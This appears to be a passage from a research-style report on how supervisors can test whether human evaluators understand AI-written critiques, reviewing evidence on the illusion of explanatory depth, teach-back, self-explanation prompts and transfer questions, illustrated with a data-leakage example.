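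Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists are also prone to this illusion. Scientists may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep. The researchers expect such illusions to grow as answers become easier to obtain. They did not measure these effects, but the chatbot result fits their argument.

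Technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Many participants read circular explanations, which restate that one thing causes another without saying how, such as that crushed candy can give off light because someone has crushed it. Adding a phrase about colliding charged leptons increased readers' satisfaction, by an average of 0.68 points in the first experiment. Readers assumed the jargon filled the gap in the explanation, and invented words also had this effect. Jargon did not increase satisfaction when the explanation already gave every step.

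In one experiment, 512 people predicted how good another person would find their explanations, both before and after writing them. The first predictions were higher when people had read jargon. After writing, predictions fell by 0.42 points where people had read jargon and rose by 0.17 where they had not. Each person wrote explanations in both conditions, so a general loss of confidence can't account for the pattern. The pattern is therefore better evidence that explaining can correct a judgment about a particular item than a simple fall would be.

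Another 421 people then judged the explanations. Writers in every condition underrated their own work, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who had read jargon to overrate it. Jargon instead harmed writers' ability to predict how their explanations would be judged. In a subsample of 374 writers, 77.7% of the explanations written after reading jargon did not use the jargon, and for these, the ratings writers gave in advance were not reliably related to the judges' ratings. Only the ratings they gave after trying to explain were related to the judges'.

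Critics' sentences are often full of such terms. Daniel may assume that "held-out cases" covers whatever he is missing, until he has to do without the phrase. But the critique of the 100 predictors names a real cause, so it isn't circular, and it may not inflate readers' sense of understanding as much as the candy explanation did.

### How the two errors combine

In the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Poor metacomprehension is a different error, in which readers badly rank how well they understand different texts, putting only about 62 of 100 pairs in the right order on average. Someone who rated their understanding of every critique exactly two points too high would have a serious illusion but still rank the critiques perfectly. Research on the illusion also uses a different measure, usually comparing a self-rating with a later self-rating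 instead of a test score.

Both errors can occur when people learn from an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) suggests that viewers overestimate what they have learned partly because they mistake understanding what happens in a physical process for understanding what causes it. A critique that explains a mechanism can lead to the same confusion, and an evaluator who only rates their understanding produces nothing that might correct that confusion.

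An example with invented numbers shows how the errors might add up. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 critiques, understands 50, and has to flag the rest for a second reader. Because of the illusion, the evaluator flags only 20. If they rank how well they understood each critique as accurately as the average reader does, about 12 of those 20 will be critiques they did not understand, and the other 38 they did not understand will go unflagged.

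| | Flags 20 critiques | Flags 50 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Average ranking | 38 missed | 22 missed |
| Perfect ranking | 30 missed | 0 missed |

Removing the illusion alone would cut the misses from 38 to 22, but the evaluator would also send the second reader 22 critiques that needed no second look. Perfecting the ranking alone would still leave 30 misses, because the evaluator would stop flagging too soon. Asking evaluators to explain each critique might help with both problems, but the Waterloo experiments found a general loss of confidence, which could lead evaluators to flag critiques they had understood.

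The two errors may also be linked, because the illusion could distort how an evaluator ranks their understanding of different critiques as well as inflate their ratings. Some critiques point out a wrong fact, such as a date in a summary that doesn't match the passage, and others describe a mechanism, such as the effect of selecting predictors too early. If the illusion is larger for mechanisms, an evaluator who reads both kinds will overrate their understanding of the second kind more. Daniel might rate his understanding of both critiques a 6, though he fully understood the one about the date and barely understood the one about the predictors. His ranking would then be distorted for the critiques where a second reader is most useful. This follows from the experiments on devices and facts, but a test on real critiques would be needed to show how large the distortion is.

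## Teach-back

In teach-back, a person restates in their own words what they have just been told, and whoever told them corrects any mistakes and asks again until they get it right. This produces an explanation that a supervisor can mark, unlike a rating of one's own understanding. The method comes from both British research on learning in the 1970s and the practice of doctors and nurses who ask patients to restate the instructions they were given.

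### Pask and Scott's experiments

Gordon Pask, a British psychologist and cybernetician, developed a theory of learning called conversation theory with Bernard Scott and others. The overview *Conversation theory* covers three decades of this work. In their experiments, a student counted as having learned a topic only after understanding it, which required both explaining the topic and deriving it from other topics. They enforced this rule through "teachback", in which a person listened to the student's explanation, and through computerised teaching systems.

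In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) compared teachback with an imitation of it. He had 62 polytechnic students study subjects such as the operon, a group of genes that bacteria switch on and off together, and a classification of imaginary animals. For one subject, students had to explain the material well enough to show they understood it. For another, they went through a similar procedure but only had to give correct responses. Pask then compared each student's score on a later test with their score on an earlier one. The group averages were 84% to 116% of the earlier scores after real teachback and 38% to 71% after the imitation. Every student did worse after the imitation.

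In another experiment, 11 sixth-form students used a computerised system that made them explain each topic. They averaged 96.5 on a written test. Two groups of ten, who only had to answer a few multiple-choice questions correctly on each topic, averaged about 67. The students who explained also spent less time per topic, so extra study can't account for their higher scores. But the groups were small, and Pask's tests tended to emphasise explanation, which these students had been practising.

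### The clinical loop

Doctors and nurses use teach-back because "Do you understand?" is a poor question. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, patients often say yes because they wrongly think they understand, or because they are embarrassed to admit that they don't. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The clinician explains something new, such as how much of a liquid medicine to give a child.
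2. The clinician makes a "framing statement", which presents the next question as a check on how clearly they explained it.
3. The patient restates the information in their own words or, for a practical skill, demonstrates it.
4. The clinician explains again whatever was missing or wrong, adapting the explanation to the patient.
5. The patient tries again, and the two repeat the cycle until the patient gets it right.

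*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that teach-back has no standard version. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) also found little guidance for health services that want to adopt it.

Clinicians use the teach-back loop mainly to find out whether they have explained something clearly. It needs changing before it can serve as a test, because every patient has given a correct answer by the end, some by repeating the last correction. A supervisor who wants to know what an evaluator understood from a critique should therefore score the first attempt, before correcting anything. The later rounds are still useful for teaching.

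### Does it improve understanding?

The study that did most to link teach-back with health was observational. In *Closing the loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and colleagues analysed recordings of visits between 38 physicians and 74 diabetes patients who had trouble understanding health information. Physicians checked whether the patient had remembered or understood something new in only 12 of 61 visits, and for 15 of 124 new concepts. After adjustment for other factors, patients whose physicians checked had 15 times the odds of good blood sugar control. The 95% confidence interval was 2 to 111, so the size of the association is almost unknown. Physicians who check may also look after their patients better in other ways, which could explain the association. According to UCSF's announcement of the study, *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), checking did not require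 longer visits.

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), a randomised trial, gives a more modest estimate. It assigned 575 patients awaiting surgery at seven US veterans' medical centres to the usual computer-based consent process, either alone or with repeat-back, in which patients recount what the clinician has told them. On a questionnaire about their operation, the repeat-back group then averaged 71.4% and the other group 68.2% (p = 0.03). On a 20-question test, that would be less than one extra correct answer. The gain was largest, at 5.7 points, for patients about to have surgery on the main artery of the neck. Repeat-back took clinicians an extra 2.6 minutes per patient.

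*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), the most recent systematic review, covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The best results were for medicine doses. In one trial, 5.4% of caregivers who had teach-back made a dosing error with a daily medicine, compared with 47.8% of those who had standard counselling. But the teach-back group also received plain-language instructions with pictures, a demonstration and a standard measuring device, any of which could have prevented errors.

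One of the nine trials came much closer to isolating teach-back. In it, 85 caregivers were taught with visual aids how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and about half of them also did teach-back. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). In a trial on childhood diabetes, teach-back did about as well as multimedia lessons. Şenol and colleagues rated none of the trials' main results as having a low risk of bias.

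Reviews of research on adults disagree about whether teach-back improves knowledge. A 2026 meta-analysis described by Şenol and colleagues found no consistent effect, though it found improvements in patients' confidence and health behaviour. A scoping review from the same year, *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, lists knowledge and understanding among the most consistent benefits. The meta-analysis deserves more weight because scoping reviews map what studies have reported and usually give less attention to the studies' quality.

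Pask found far larger effects than any of the clinical studies that isolated the effect of teach-back well. His students worked for many hours under a strict standard, whereas the surgical patients recounted a single conversation. An evaluator who restates a critique in two minutes is more like the patients and will probably learn only a little from it.

### Can an outsider read understanding from a restatement?

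The trials compare people who restated information with people who didn't, so even a large benefit would not show that teach-back measures understanding. A supervisor needs to know whether evaluators who give good restatements understand more than those who give poor ones. To find out, researchers have to rate the restatements and compare the ratings with results on an independent test of understanding.

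Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, tested how well teachers could judge the comprehension of Dutch schoolchildren aged about 12. The children read six short texts on animals and regions of the world, three in each session. After reading each set of three, some wrote up to five keywords for each text, some wrote a summary and some wrote nothing. They then answered five multiple-choice questions per text. Their teachers, who had read the texts and the questions, saw what each child had written, if anything, and predicted the child's scores.

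The teachers' predictions were no better than guessing. In 14 classes, the average gamma between a teacher's predictions for a child and that child's scores was −0.02, and seeing keywords or summaries made no significant difference. Teachers are usually much better at judging which children are doing well overall. A meta-analysis of 75 studies found a correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments and pupils' achievement. A supervisor might likewise know that Ruth is generally a better evaluator than Daniel, but be unable to tell which of Daniel's five critiques he misunderstood.

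The teachers may have relied on what they already knew about each child, so the researchers removed the names and asked 15 other teachers to judge the work of 20 children. Gamma was 0.23 for keywords and −0.10 for summaries, which means the teachers ordered about 61 of 100 pairs of texts correctly from keywords and about 45 from summaries. The keywords and summaries came from different children, ten in each group, so the gap may partly reflect which children the researchers happened to pick.

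Longer answers were harder to interpret. Two trained raters sorted the ideas in a sample of the children's writing into categories such as main idea, detail and error. They agreed on 86% of keywords but only 68% of the ideas in summaries. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, agreement on summaries was 66%, and the researchers gave up analysing the summaries.

The teachers may also have looked for the wrong things. Most reported looking for the main ideas of the text, but in the first experiment the number of main ideas among a child's keywords did not reliably predict the child's score. The teachers in that experiment even predicted higher scores for texts on which a child had listed more incorrect keywords. In the second experiment, only one teacher mentioned considering whether the child's writing would help answer the questions.

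These results probably understate what a supervisor could learn from an evaluator. The summaries averaged 30 words, and 12-year-olds often struggle to write them. The tests mostly covered facts stated in the texts, and they were short, which makes scores noisy and hard to predict. In research with university students, the number of ideas in a summary and its overlap with a model summary both predicted test scores. But nobody asked the children to explain why anything in the texts was true. A child could write a good summary without showing whether they understood how its statements fit together, and so could an evaluator summarizing a critique.

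### A rubric for an explained flaw

A supervisor can avoid some of these problems by asking for specific things and deciding in advance what counts as an answer. MDedge reproduces a medical example from the National Quality Forum, a US organisation that sets health care standards. In that example, patients should be able to explain in everyday words what is wrong with them, what the treatment involves, and its risks, benefits and alternatives, and repeating what the clinician said is not enough.

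For a flaw in an AI's output, the rubric needs the cause, the reason it is wrong, its consequence and a repair. Applied to the critique of the 100 predictors, it might look like this:

| Element | What earns the mark |
|---|---|
| Cause | The AI chose the predictors using everyone's labels, including those of people it later left out |
| Why it is wrong | Some predictors match the left-out people's labels by chance, and the selection favours them, so the test on those people is too easy |
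| Consequence | The 3% is probably far too low and doesn't show how well the classifier would do on new patients |
| Repair | Choose the predictors again in each round, using only the people who are not left out |

Suppose that a supervisor asks Daniel and Ruth to explain the critique to a colleague who has seen the analysis. Daniel writes:

> The AI used the labels of people meant to be kept back for testing when it picked its 100 predictors. Test data has to stay separate from training data, or the result isn't valid. They should redo the analysis with the two kept apart.

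Ruth writes:

> With 5,000 measurements and only 50 people, some measurements will line up with the disease by luck. The AI used all 50 people to find the 100 that lined up best. When it then leaves a few people out and tests on them, it does well because it's using measurements it picked partly for fitting those same people. 3% is much too optimistic, and the AI could be doing no better than a coin toss on new patients. You'd have to leave people out first, pick the measurements from whoever remains, and start again each time.

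| Element | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1: says whose labels the AI used | 1: says the AI used all 50 people |
| Why it is wrong | 0: cites a rule but no reason for it | 1: traces the chance matches into the test |
| Consequence | 0: "isn't valid" doesn't say how the 3% is wrong | 1: says the 3% is too low and what that could mean for new patients |
| Repair | 0: doesn't say that the selection has to be repeated | 1: moves the selection inside each round |
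| Total | 1 | 4 |

Daniel's answer is fluent, and everything in it is roughly true. His only mark is for the cause, which the critique had already given him. If the critic model had added "the selection should be repeated in each round", he could have copied that too and scored 2. The supervisor therefore has to write the rubric with the critique at hand and give most weight to what the critique leaves out. In this case, a sensible rule would be that nobody passes without the mark for why it is wrong, whatever their total. Teach-back is also a weaker test when the critique is long and thorough, because the evaluator has more to copy.

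Scorers should give no marks for a technical term by itself, since an evaluator who writes "this is data leakage" has named the flaw without explaining it. They should also record false statements, because an evaluator could earn all four marks and still wrongly claim that the critique proves the 5,000 measurements useless.

Some answers will still be borderline; a lenient scorer might accept Daniel's "keep the two apart" as a repair. If two scorers agreed on each of the four elements 66% of the time, as Engelen's raters did on summaries, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would give identical marks on all four for only 19% of answers. At 86%, the figure for keywords, they would do so for 55%. Yes-or-no marks should be easier to agree on than the categories those raters used, but a supervisor should still have two people score a sample independently before relying on the totals.

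### Language models as scorers

Marking explanations by hand is slow, and a language model could do it cheaply. ChatGPT marked explanations in the University of Waterloo experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, but those experiments gave only weak support for its scores.

A good way to validate a model is to check whether the evaluators it marks highly also do well on questions whose answers the critique doesn't contain. This is better than comparing its marks with those of human scorers. Agreement would show that the model can replace them, but their marks may be poor. A model that perfectly imitated the teachers in the Dutch experiment would do no better than chance at telling which texts a child had understood. The testers could also mix in answers like Daniel's, written to sound good while explaining nothing, and count how many the model passes.

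If the same model writes the critiques and scores the explanations, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, it could wrongly criticize an analysis that selected predictors by variance, then give full marks to an evaluator who explained that criticism and none to one who explained why it was false. A rubric written by someone who has checked the analysis would reduce this risk, because the scorer would no longer have to determine the right answer.

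### Parroting, poor fluency and borrowed answers

Pask knew that people can produce an explanation without understanding it. He described a student who says that a termite's nest is like an ant hill, and that an ant hill is like a city. When asked what an ant hill is like, the student may give a respectable account of insects that signal to each other with chemicals. But if the student can't say how that account applies to a city, the comparison is empty. When Pask replaced explanation with multiple-choice questions, he found more of these empty comparisons among students who preferred a broad view of a subject.

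A supervisor can use the same kind of follow-up with Daniel by asking, "Why does it matter that the labels were used, if every person was still tested on a classifier trained without them?" He probably couldn't answer, because the critique contains no answer to copy. But an evaluator who has memorised a textbook account of this mistake could answer several follow-ups and still miss the same mistake in an unfamiliar form. Teach-back alone would not reveal this.

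Other people understand more than they can put into words. Ruth might be writing in her third language, or she might see at once what is wrong with an analysis but explain it badly. Poor writing can distract scorers, and three of the teachers in the second Dutch experiment said they had considered spelling when judging keywords. It helps to use a rubric that covers only content and to let people show what they know in another way, as clinicians do when they ask a parent to measure out a dose. Ruth could point to the line of code that selects the predictors and move it to the right place. A poor restatement is therefore weaker evidence than a good one, and a supervisor should try another check before concluding that the evaluator didn't understand.

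The third problem, a newer one, is that an evaluator working at a screen can paste the critique into a chatbot and get an answer as good as Ruth's within seconds. An unsupervised written teach-back is therefore little evidence that the person who submitted it understood the critique. Bodkin and colleagues exclude AI help from their proposed comprehension audits for this reason. Evaluators can still use a chatbot while studying the critique, since its explanation may help them understand it, but they have to explain the flaw without one.

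In practice that means a live conversation, which takes time. If each one took 2.6 minutes, the extra time in the surgical trial, an evaluator who read 40 critiques a day would spend an hour and three-quarters explaining them. Checking four at random would take about ten minutes. Evaluators shouldn't learn which four until they have given all their verdicts, because otherwise they could study those critiques carefully and skim the rest.

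## Self-explanation prompts

A self-explanation prompt is a request for readers to explain to themselves, as they read, why a step or statement holds. Unlike teach-back, which follows an explanation and needs a listener who corrects mistakes, self-explanation has no audience and is mainly meant to help the reader learn. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, notes that readers may explain silently, and that what they say aloud may make sense only to them. Self-explanation is therefore an awkward way to test whether an evaluator understood a critique, though it may help the evaluator understand it.

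### Evidence that explaining helps

The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-explanations* (1989). They had eight college students study three worked examples in mechanics and say what they understood as they read. Such examples often don't give reasons for their steps, like choosing the direction of the axes. The four students who later did best on a set of problems averaged 82% and had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four. The better students also explained when a step applies. An evaluator needs similar knowledge to say where a flaw would recur.

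The better students may have explained more only because they already understood more. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether explaining itself helps. In the study, 24 eighth-grade students read a 101-sentence text on blood circulation. Fourteen explained each sentence after reading it, and the researchers also asked them about the purpose of parts such as the septum, the wall that divides the heart. The other ten read the text twice.

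Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, the rises were 22.6 and 12.5 points. For one of these, students had to explain why a hole in the septum would make the body get oxygen less efficiently, although the text never said what the septum was for. By the end, 8 of the 14 explainers had a correct model of the circulation, compared with 2 of the 9 rereaders who had started without one. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the explainers' favour about 11% of the time. The explainers spent about two hours on the text and the rereaders about one, so the extra study time could account for some of the gain.

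A later meta-analysis of 69 comparisons and 5,917 participants makes the benefit more certain. Bisra first published it with four colleagues in 2018 and later included it in a thesis. Prompts raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65), so an average student with prompts would score higher than about 71% of those without. Most studies did not report how long each group took, but in five comparisons where the times were similar, the benefit was still 0.41. In eight comparisons where people had to justify someone else's decision, much as an evaluator might justify a critic's objection, the benefit was 0.43.

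Prompted readers also scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than readers who received a ready-made explanation. This estimate comes from only six comparisons, but it suggests that a longer critique may be a poor substitute for getting the evaluator to think.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains in mathematics immediately after self-explanation prompts, but much less evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay. It is uncertain whether self-explaining makes readers better judges of their own understanding, because that effect was not statistically significant in the meta-analysis of metacomprehension methods.

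### Filling gaps and revising a model

Chi and colleagues counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. One student read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. She added that the septum keeps the two kinds of blood from mixing, which filled a gap in the text. About 41% of the self-explanations connected a sentence with earlier ones, and at least 30% drew on common sense or background knowledge.

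Explaining can also expose a mistake in what the reader already believes. Another student first thought that blood went from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that the blood returned to the heart, he explained that it had to go back there before going anywhere else. Chi and colleagues think working sentence by sentence makes such conflicts easier to notice and repair, because the reader has to change only one link at a time.

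The critique of the 100 predictors leaves a gap too, because it doesn't mention chance matches, so Ruth has to supply those herself. If Daniel tried to explain why the selection step matters, he might notice that the critique conflicts with his trust in the cross-validation that followed.

About a quarter of the self-explanations in each of Chi's studies were wrong, apparently without harming learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences gave students a chance to correct their mistakes, because the text was always right. Evaluators don't have this chance when a critique is only one sentence long or is false.

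### Reading mathematical proofs

Proofs are closer to critiques than biology texts are, because the reader has to decide whether an argument works. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes earlier research in which undergraduates rarely spent more than two minutes judging an argument, and some were willing to accept one even after finding a logical flaw in it. Hodds and colleagues suspected that many students could reason well enough but did not read thoroughly, so they wrote a short training booklet to help them read more carefully.

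According to Loughborough University, which developed it, the booklet teaches students to question each statement and relate it to other statements and to what they already know. It also teaches them to distinguish self-explanation from paraphrasing and from monitoring, which means commenting on how well the reading is going. For example, a proof that there is no smallest positive number might suppose that *r* is the smallest and then consider half of *r*. "Now they halve *r*" is a paraphrase, and "OK, I follow that" is monitoring. A self-explanation would be "half of *r* is still positive and it's smaller than *r*, so *r* wasn't the smallest after all."

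In the first of three experiments, students who had the training gave better explanations and scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test. In the second, trained students moved their attention around the proof more often. In the third, 15 minutes of self-study during a lecture improved comprehension, and the improvement lasted. Training this short would be practical for evaluators. But the experiments measured how well students understood proofs, so they don't show whether the training also helps people reject bad arguments.

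Hodds and colleagues also describe a 2010 study in which students given proofs with annotations and recorded commentary retained less than students who spent the same time on the plain text. This may be because the commentary left them less to explain for themselves. An AI critic that spells out every step could have the same drawback. But prompts may be unnecessary when the teaching is already good. In a 2009 study, children who received conceptual instruction did no better when it came with prompts.

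### Explaining why a solution is wrong

Evaluators have to explain errors, and several studies have asked schoolchildren to do the same. In *The Effectiveness of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009), 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students learned about the size of decimals. Those who compared incorrect examples with correct ones learned more about the right procedures and remembered more of the key concepts than those who compared only correct examples.

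In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle school students work on decimals. One group explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while the other solved and explained equivalent problems. The first group did better on a delayed test. Both groups gave explanations, so the advantage probably came from studying or correcting the errors. According to the Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, students in the first group also judged their own test performance more accurately, though they liked the lesson less.

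Studying errors may not help people who know little about the subject. Durkin (2012), in *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, raised the possibility that such students would find errors overwhelming. Große and Renkl (2007) reported that, with probability problems, students with good prior knowledge did better on unfamiliar problems after studying a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, but students with poor prior knowledge did better after studying only correct ones. In the decimals study by Adams and colleagues, however, students of varying ability benefited, possibly because the tutoring system guided them.

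Ruth would therefore probably gain more than Daniel from explaining a flawed analysis on its own. Daniel might need to see it beside a correct version, which repeats the selection in each round, before he could say what was wrong.

### Three prompts for one critique

A prompt can point to the gap in a critique or leave the evaluator to find it. The table shows three prompts for the critique of the 100 predictors, from vague to specific, with answers Daniel might give.

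| Prompt | Daniel's answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Explain this critique to yourself. | "The AI used the labels of people it later tested on." | What he adds unaided, which here is nothing |
| Why does it matter whose labels the selection used? | "Test data has to stay separate from training data." | Whether he can give a reason or only a rule |
| A useless measurement happens to be high in most of the 25 people with the disease, including Anna. The AI selects it. What happens when cross-validation leaves Anna out and tests the classifier on her? | "It'll probably get her right, because the AI picked that measurement partly for fitting her." | Whether he can follow a chance match into the test once someone has pointed it out |

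The question about Anna reveals most of what the critique leaves out. If Daniel answers it correctly, he may have only just learned why the labels matter. That is useful for teaching, but it is weak evidence that he understood the critique. A supervisor could ask the three questions in order and note how much help Daniel needed before he gave the reason.

It is less clear which kind of prompt teaches people most. In Bisra's meta-analysis, the average benefit was 0.68 for general prompts and 0.51 for prompts about specific content, a difference that could be due to chance. Bisra then ran an online experiment with 126 people who read short passages. Those given general prompts did better on short-answer comprehension questions than those given specific prompts or none, though the groups did not differ detectably in recall. Bisra had expected general prompts to help comprehension because they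 let readers fill the gaps in their own knowledge. But a reader like Daniel may not know that he has a gap. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger immediate benefits in mathematics when students had help producing good explanations.

### When explaining strengthens a false belief

All three prompts encourage Daniel to reason as if the critique were true. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true.

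*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the first demonstration, published in 1977, that explaining an event makes people think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later do something in particular, such as commit suicide. Other researchers found similar effects with elections, sports and theories about society. In a 1983 study, people who had explained such a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

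Koehler argues that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for different information and interpret what they have in the claim's favour, so other possibilities get less attention. Another theory is that explaining a claim makes the reasons for it easier to recall. Under either account, explaining a false claim can raise confidence in it as much as explaining a true one does. Tešić and Hahn also describe the link between explanation and confidence as a consistent finding.

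Suppose that Daniel receives the false critique of the second analysis, which selected predictors by variance and never used the labels. A prompt asks him why using the held-out labels would make the error rate too low, and for the first time he gets the answer right. He may then feel surer that this analysis has the flaw, because he can see how it would work. The prompt would have improved his understanding of the critique but also made him more likely to accept it, though it is false. Asking him how serious the flaw is might have the same effect, since Koehler thinks that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true is enough to make them more confident in it.

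This doesn't necessarily contradict research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which explaining lowers people's ratings of their understanding. Understanding a claim is different from believing it, so Daniel could become less sure that he understands the critique but more sure that it is right.

None of these experiments used critiques. The effect may be smaller there, because an evaluator with the code can check whether the selection used the labels, whereas nobody can look up what a patient will do in the future. Explaining a false claim may also have some value. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015), in *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference*, consider the possibility that people benefit from the process of explaining, whether or not they arrive at a true explanation. Ruth, for instance, might start to explain the false critique, look for the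 step that used the labels and discover that there isn't one.

### Explaining how the critique could be wrong

The usual remedy is to have people explain the opposite as well. Hirt and Markman cite several experiments in which this reduced the effect of the first explanation. They also cite research by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), which found that it reduces overconfidence.

Hirt and Markman's three experiments suggest that the alternative need not be the exact opposite. People who explained any second outcome tended to consider further possibilities unprompted, and their judgments became less biased. The third experiment showed that the second outcome had to seem plausible for this to work.

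This suggests giving evaluators a second prompt after the usual one: "Suppose this critique is wrong. What would have to be true of the analysis?" Daniel might answer that the selection ignored the labels, or that the AI repeated the selection inside each round using only the people it had not left out. He could check the code for either. If he were asked only whether the critique could be wrong, he might reply that AI critics sometimes make mistakes, which would give him nothing to check.

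However, Hirt and Markman measured how likely people thought various outcomes were, not how well they told true claims from false ones. Explaining how a critique could be wrong might make evaluators more sceptical of every critique, including the correct ones. Hirt and Markman considered a related possibility, that people who explain two outcomes get confused and choose answers nearer the middle of the scale, but their results counted against it. To find out whether the remedy helps, researchers would have to measure how often evaluators accept both true critiques and planted false ones, with and without the second prompt.

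### Self-explanation as a test

Self-explanations carry some information about understanding. In the circulation study, Chi and colleagues compared four students who had produced many self-explanations (87 on average) with four who had produced few (29). All four students who explained more ended with a correct model of the circulation, but only one of the others did. Both groups could report what a part of the system was for equally well when the text stated it, but when the text left it out, the students who explained more worked out 10.5 of 11 functions and the others 7.8. As with teach-back, a supervisor should therefore look for what evaluators add to a critique beyond what it states.

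Finding those additions takes work. Even among the students who explained most, only 18% of what they said went beyond the text, and one detailed pass through the recordings took 200 hours. A supervisor also can't conclude much from a short or mistaken answer, because the evaluator may have done more explaining silently or may correct the mistake a moment later. Marking such answers strictly could defeat the purpose of the prompt, because evaluators might stop trying out ideas and write only what they were sure of.

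A good answer can also be misleading. Chi and colleagues describe a student who had read about blood clots and could explain that platelets form a scab over a cut. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He had learned the textbook explanation without giving up his old one. Daniel might likewise answer all three prompts correctly and still believe that the original cross-validation was sound. To find out, a supervisor would have to ask whether he would trust the 3% himself, and why.

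## Transfer questions

A transfer question applies an explained idea to a case that was not in the explanation. Daniel can repeat the critique of the 100 predictors, and with enough prompting he may say why the labels matter. But to decide whether a different study has the same problem, he has to work out what went wrong in the original analysis and check whether it also happens in the new one.

### Near and far transfer

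Transfer is near when the new case closely resembles the old one and far when the two seem unrelated. A near case for the critique would be another medical study that selects predictors by their correlation with the disease. A far case would be an adviser who picks the ten of 5,000 fund managers with the best returns over five years, then cites those same returns as proof of their skill.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of research had not settled whether far transfer occurs, because researchers were comparing cases that were far in different ways. They proposed nine dimensions for classifying these cases. Six describe the context: the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the format. Three describe what people transfer: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for,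 and the demands on memory, such as whether people have to realise for themselves that the idea applies. Because cases vary in so many ways, Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

The question about fund managers tests far transfer in subject, but if Daniel answers it on the same form five minutes after reading the critique, it tests only near transfer in time, place and format. In his work, he might encounter the same flaw weeks later in another field, and a correct answer on the form would not show that he would recognise it then.

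### What a question requires

A question about a new case doesn't necessarily test understanding. In *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005) sort questions by whether the answer comes from memory of the text, prior knowledge or the situation model. A question tests the situation model when the answer follows from relationships the text implies but does not state. For example, one passage in early experiments linked hunger to the level of glucose in the blood. The test question introduced insulin, which lowers glucose, so readers had to apply the link to something new.

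Three questions about the 100 predictors show the difference:

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whose labels did the selection use? | Everyone's, including those of the held-out people | Memory of the critique |
| What does cross-validation do with each group? | Leaves it out of training, then tests on it | Prior knowledge |
| Would the 3% be more or less misleading if the AI had chosen from 200 measurements instead of 5,000? | Less, because fewer of them would match the labels closely by chance | A situation model |

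A transfer question can ask about implied relationships only if the text contains them. Wiley and colleagues examined 14 passages from a set used in many metacomprehension studies and found that only six were mainly explanatory. Another passage stated that correlation does not establish causation but did not really explain why. The critique of the 100 predictors has the same limitation, so answering a transfer question about it depends heavily on what the evaluator already knows about cross-validation.

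A supervisor can measure this by giving the question to people who have not read the critique. If they do as well as those who have, the question can't show what the critique taught. It may still show whether Ruth understands the flaw, even if she learned about it years before reading the critique.

A question can also measure agreement instead of understanding. One of the 14 passages opposed capital punishment because nobody can undo or compensate for a wrongful execution. Readers then had to judge whether a statement about amputation and artificial limbs was true. A reader who understood the argument could still answer "false" because they rejected its values. Wiley and colleagues suggest asking whether a new statement supports or opposes the writer's position. A supervisor could ask, "If this critique is right, does its objection also apply to this study?" An evaluator who rejects a false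 critique could still show that they understood it.

### Three questions from one critique

The first question hides the same flaw in a different kind of study:

> An AI has 2,000 chest scans, four from each of 500 patients, labelled with the patient's diagnosis. It puts a random 80% of the scans in a training set and the rest in a test set. A classifier trained on the training set has an error rate of 4% on the test set. Is 4% a good estimate of its error rate on new patients?

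It does not, because with this split more than 99% of the test scans come from patients who also have a scan in the training set. The classifier can learn to recognise a patient's anatomy and repeat the diagnosis, which lowers its test error but doesn't help with new patients. As with the 100 predictors, the test patients' diagnoses have already influenced the classifier.

The question leaves out the fact that the same patients appear in both sets, because including it would let Daniel answer correctly by applying his rule that test data should stay separate from training data. Without that fact, he may notice that no scan is in both sets and conclude that the study is sound.

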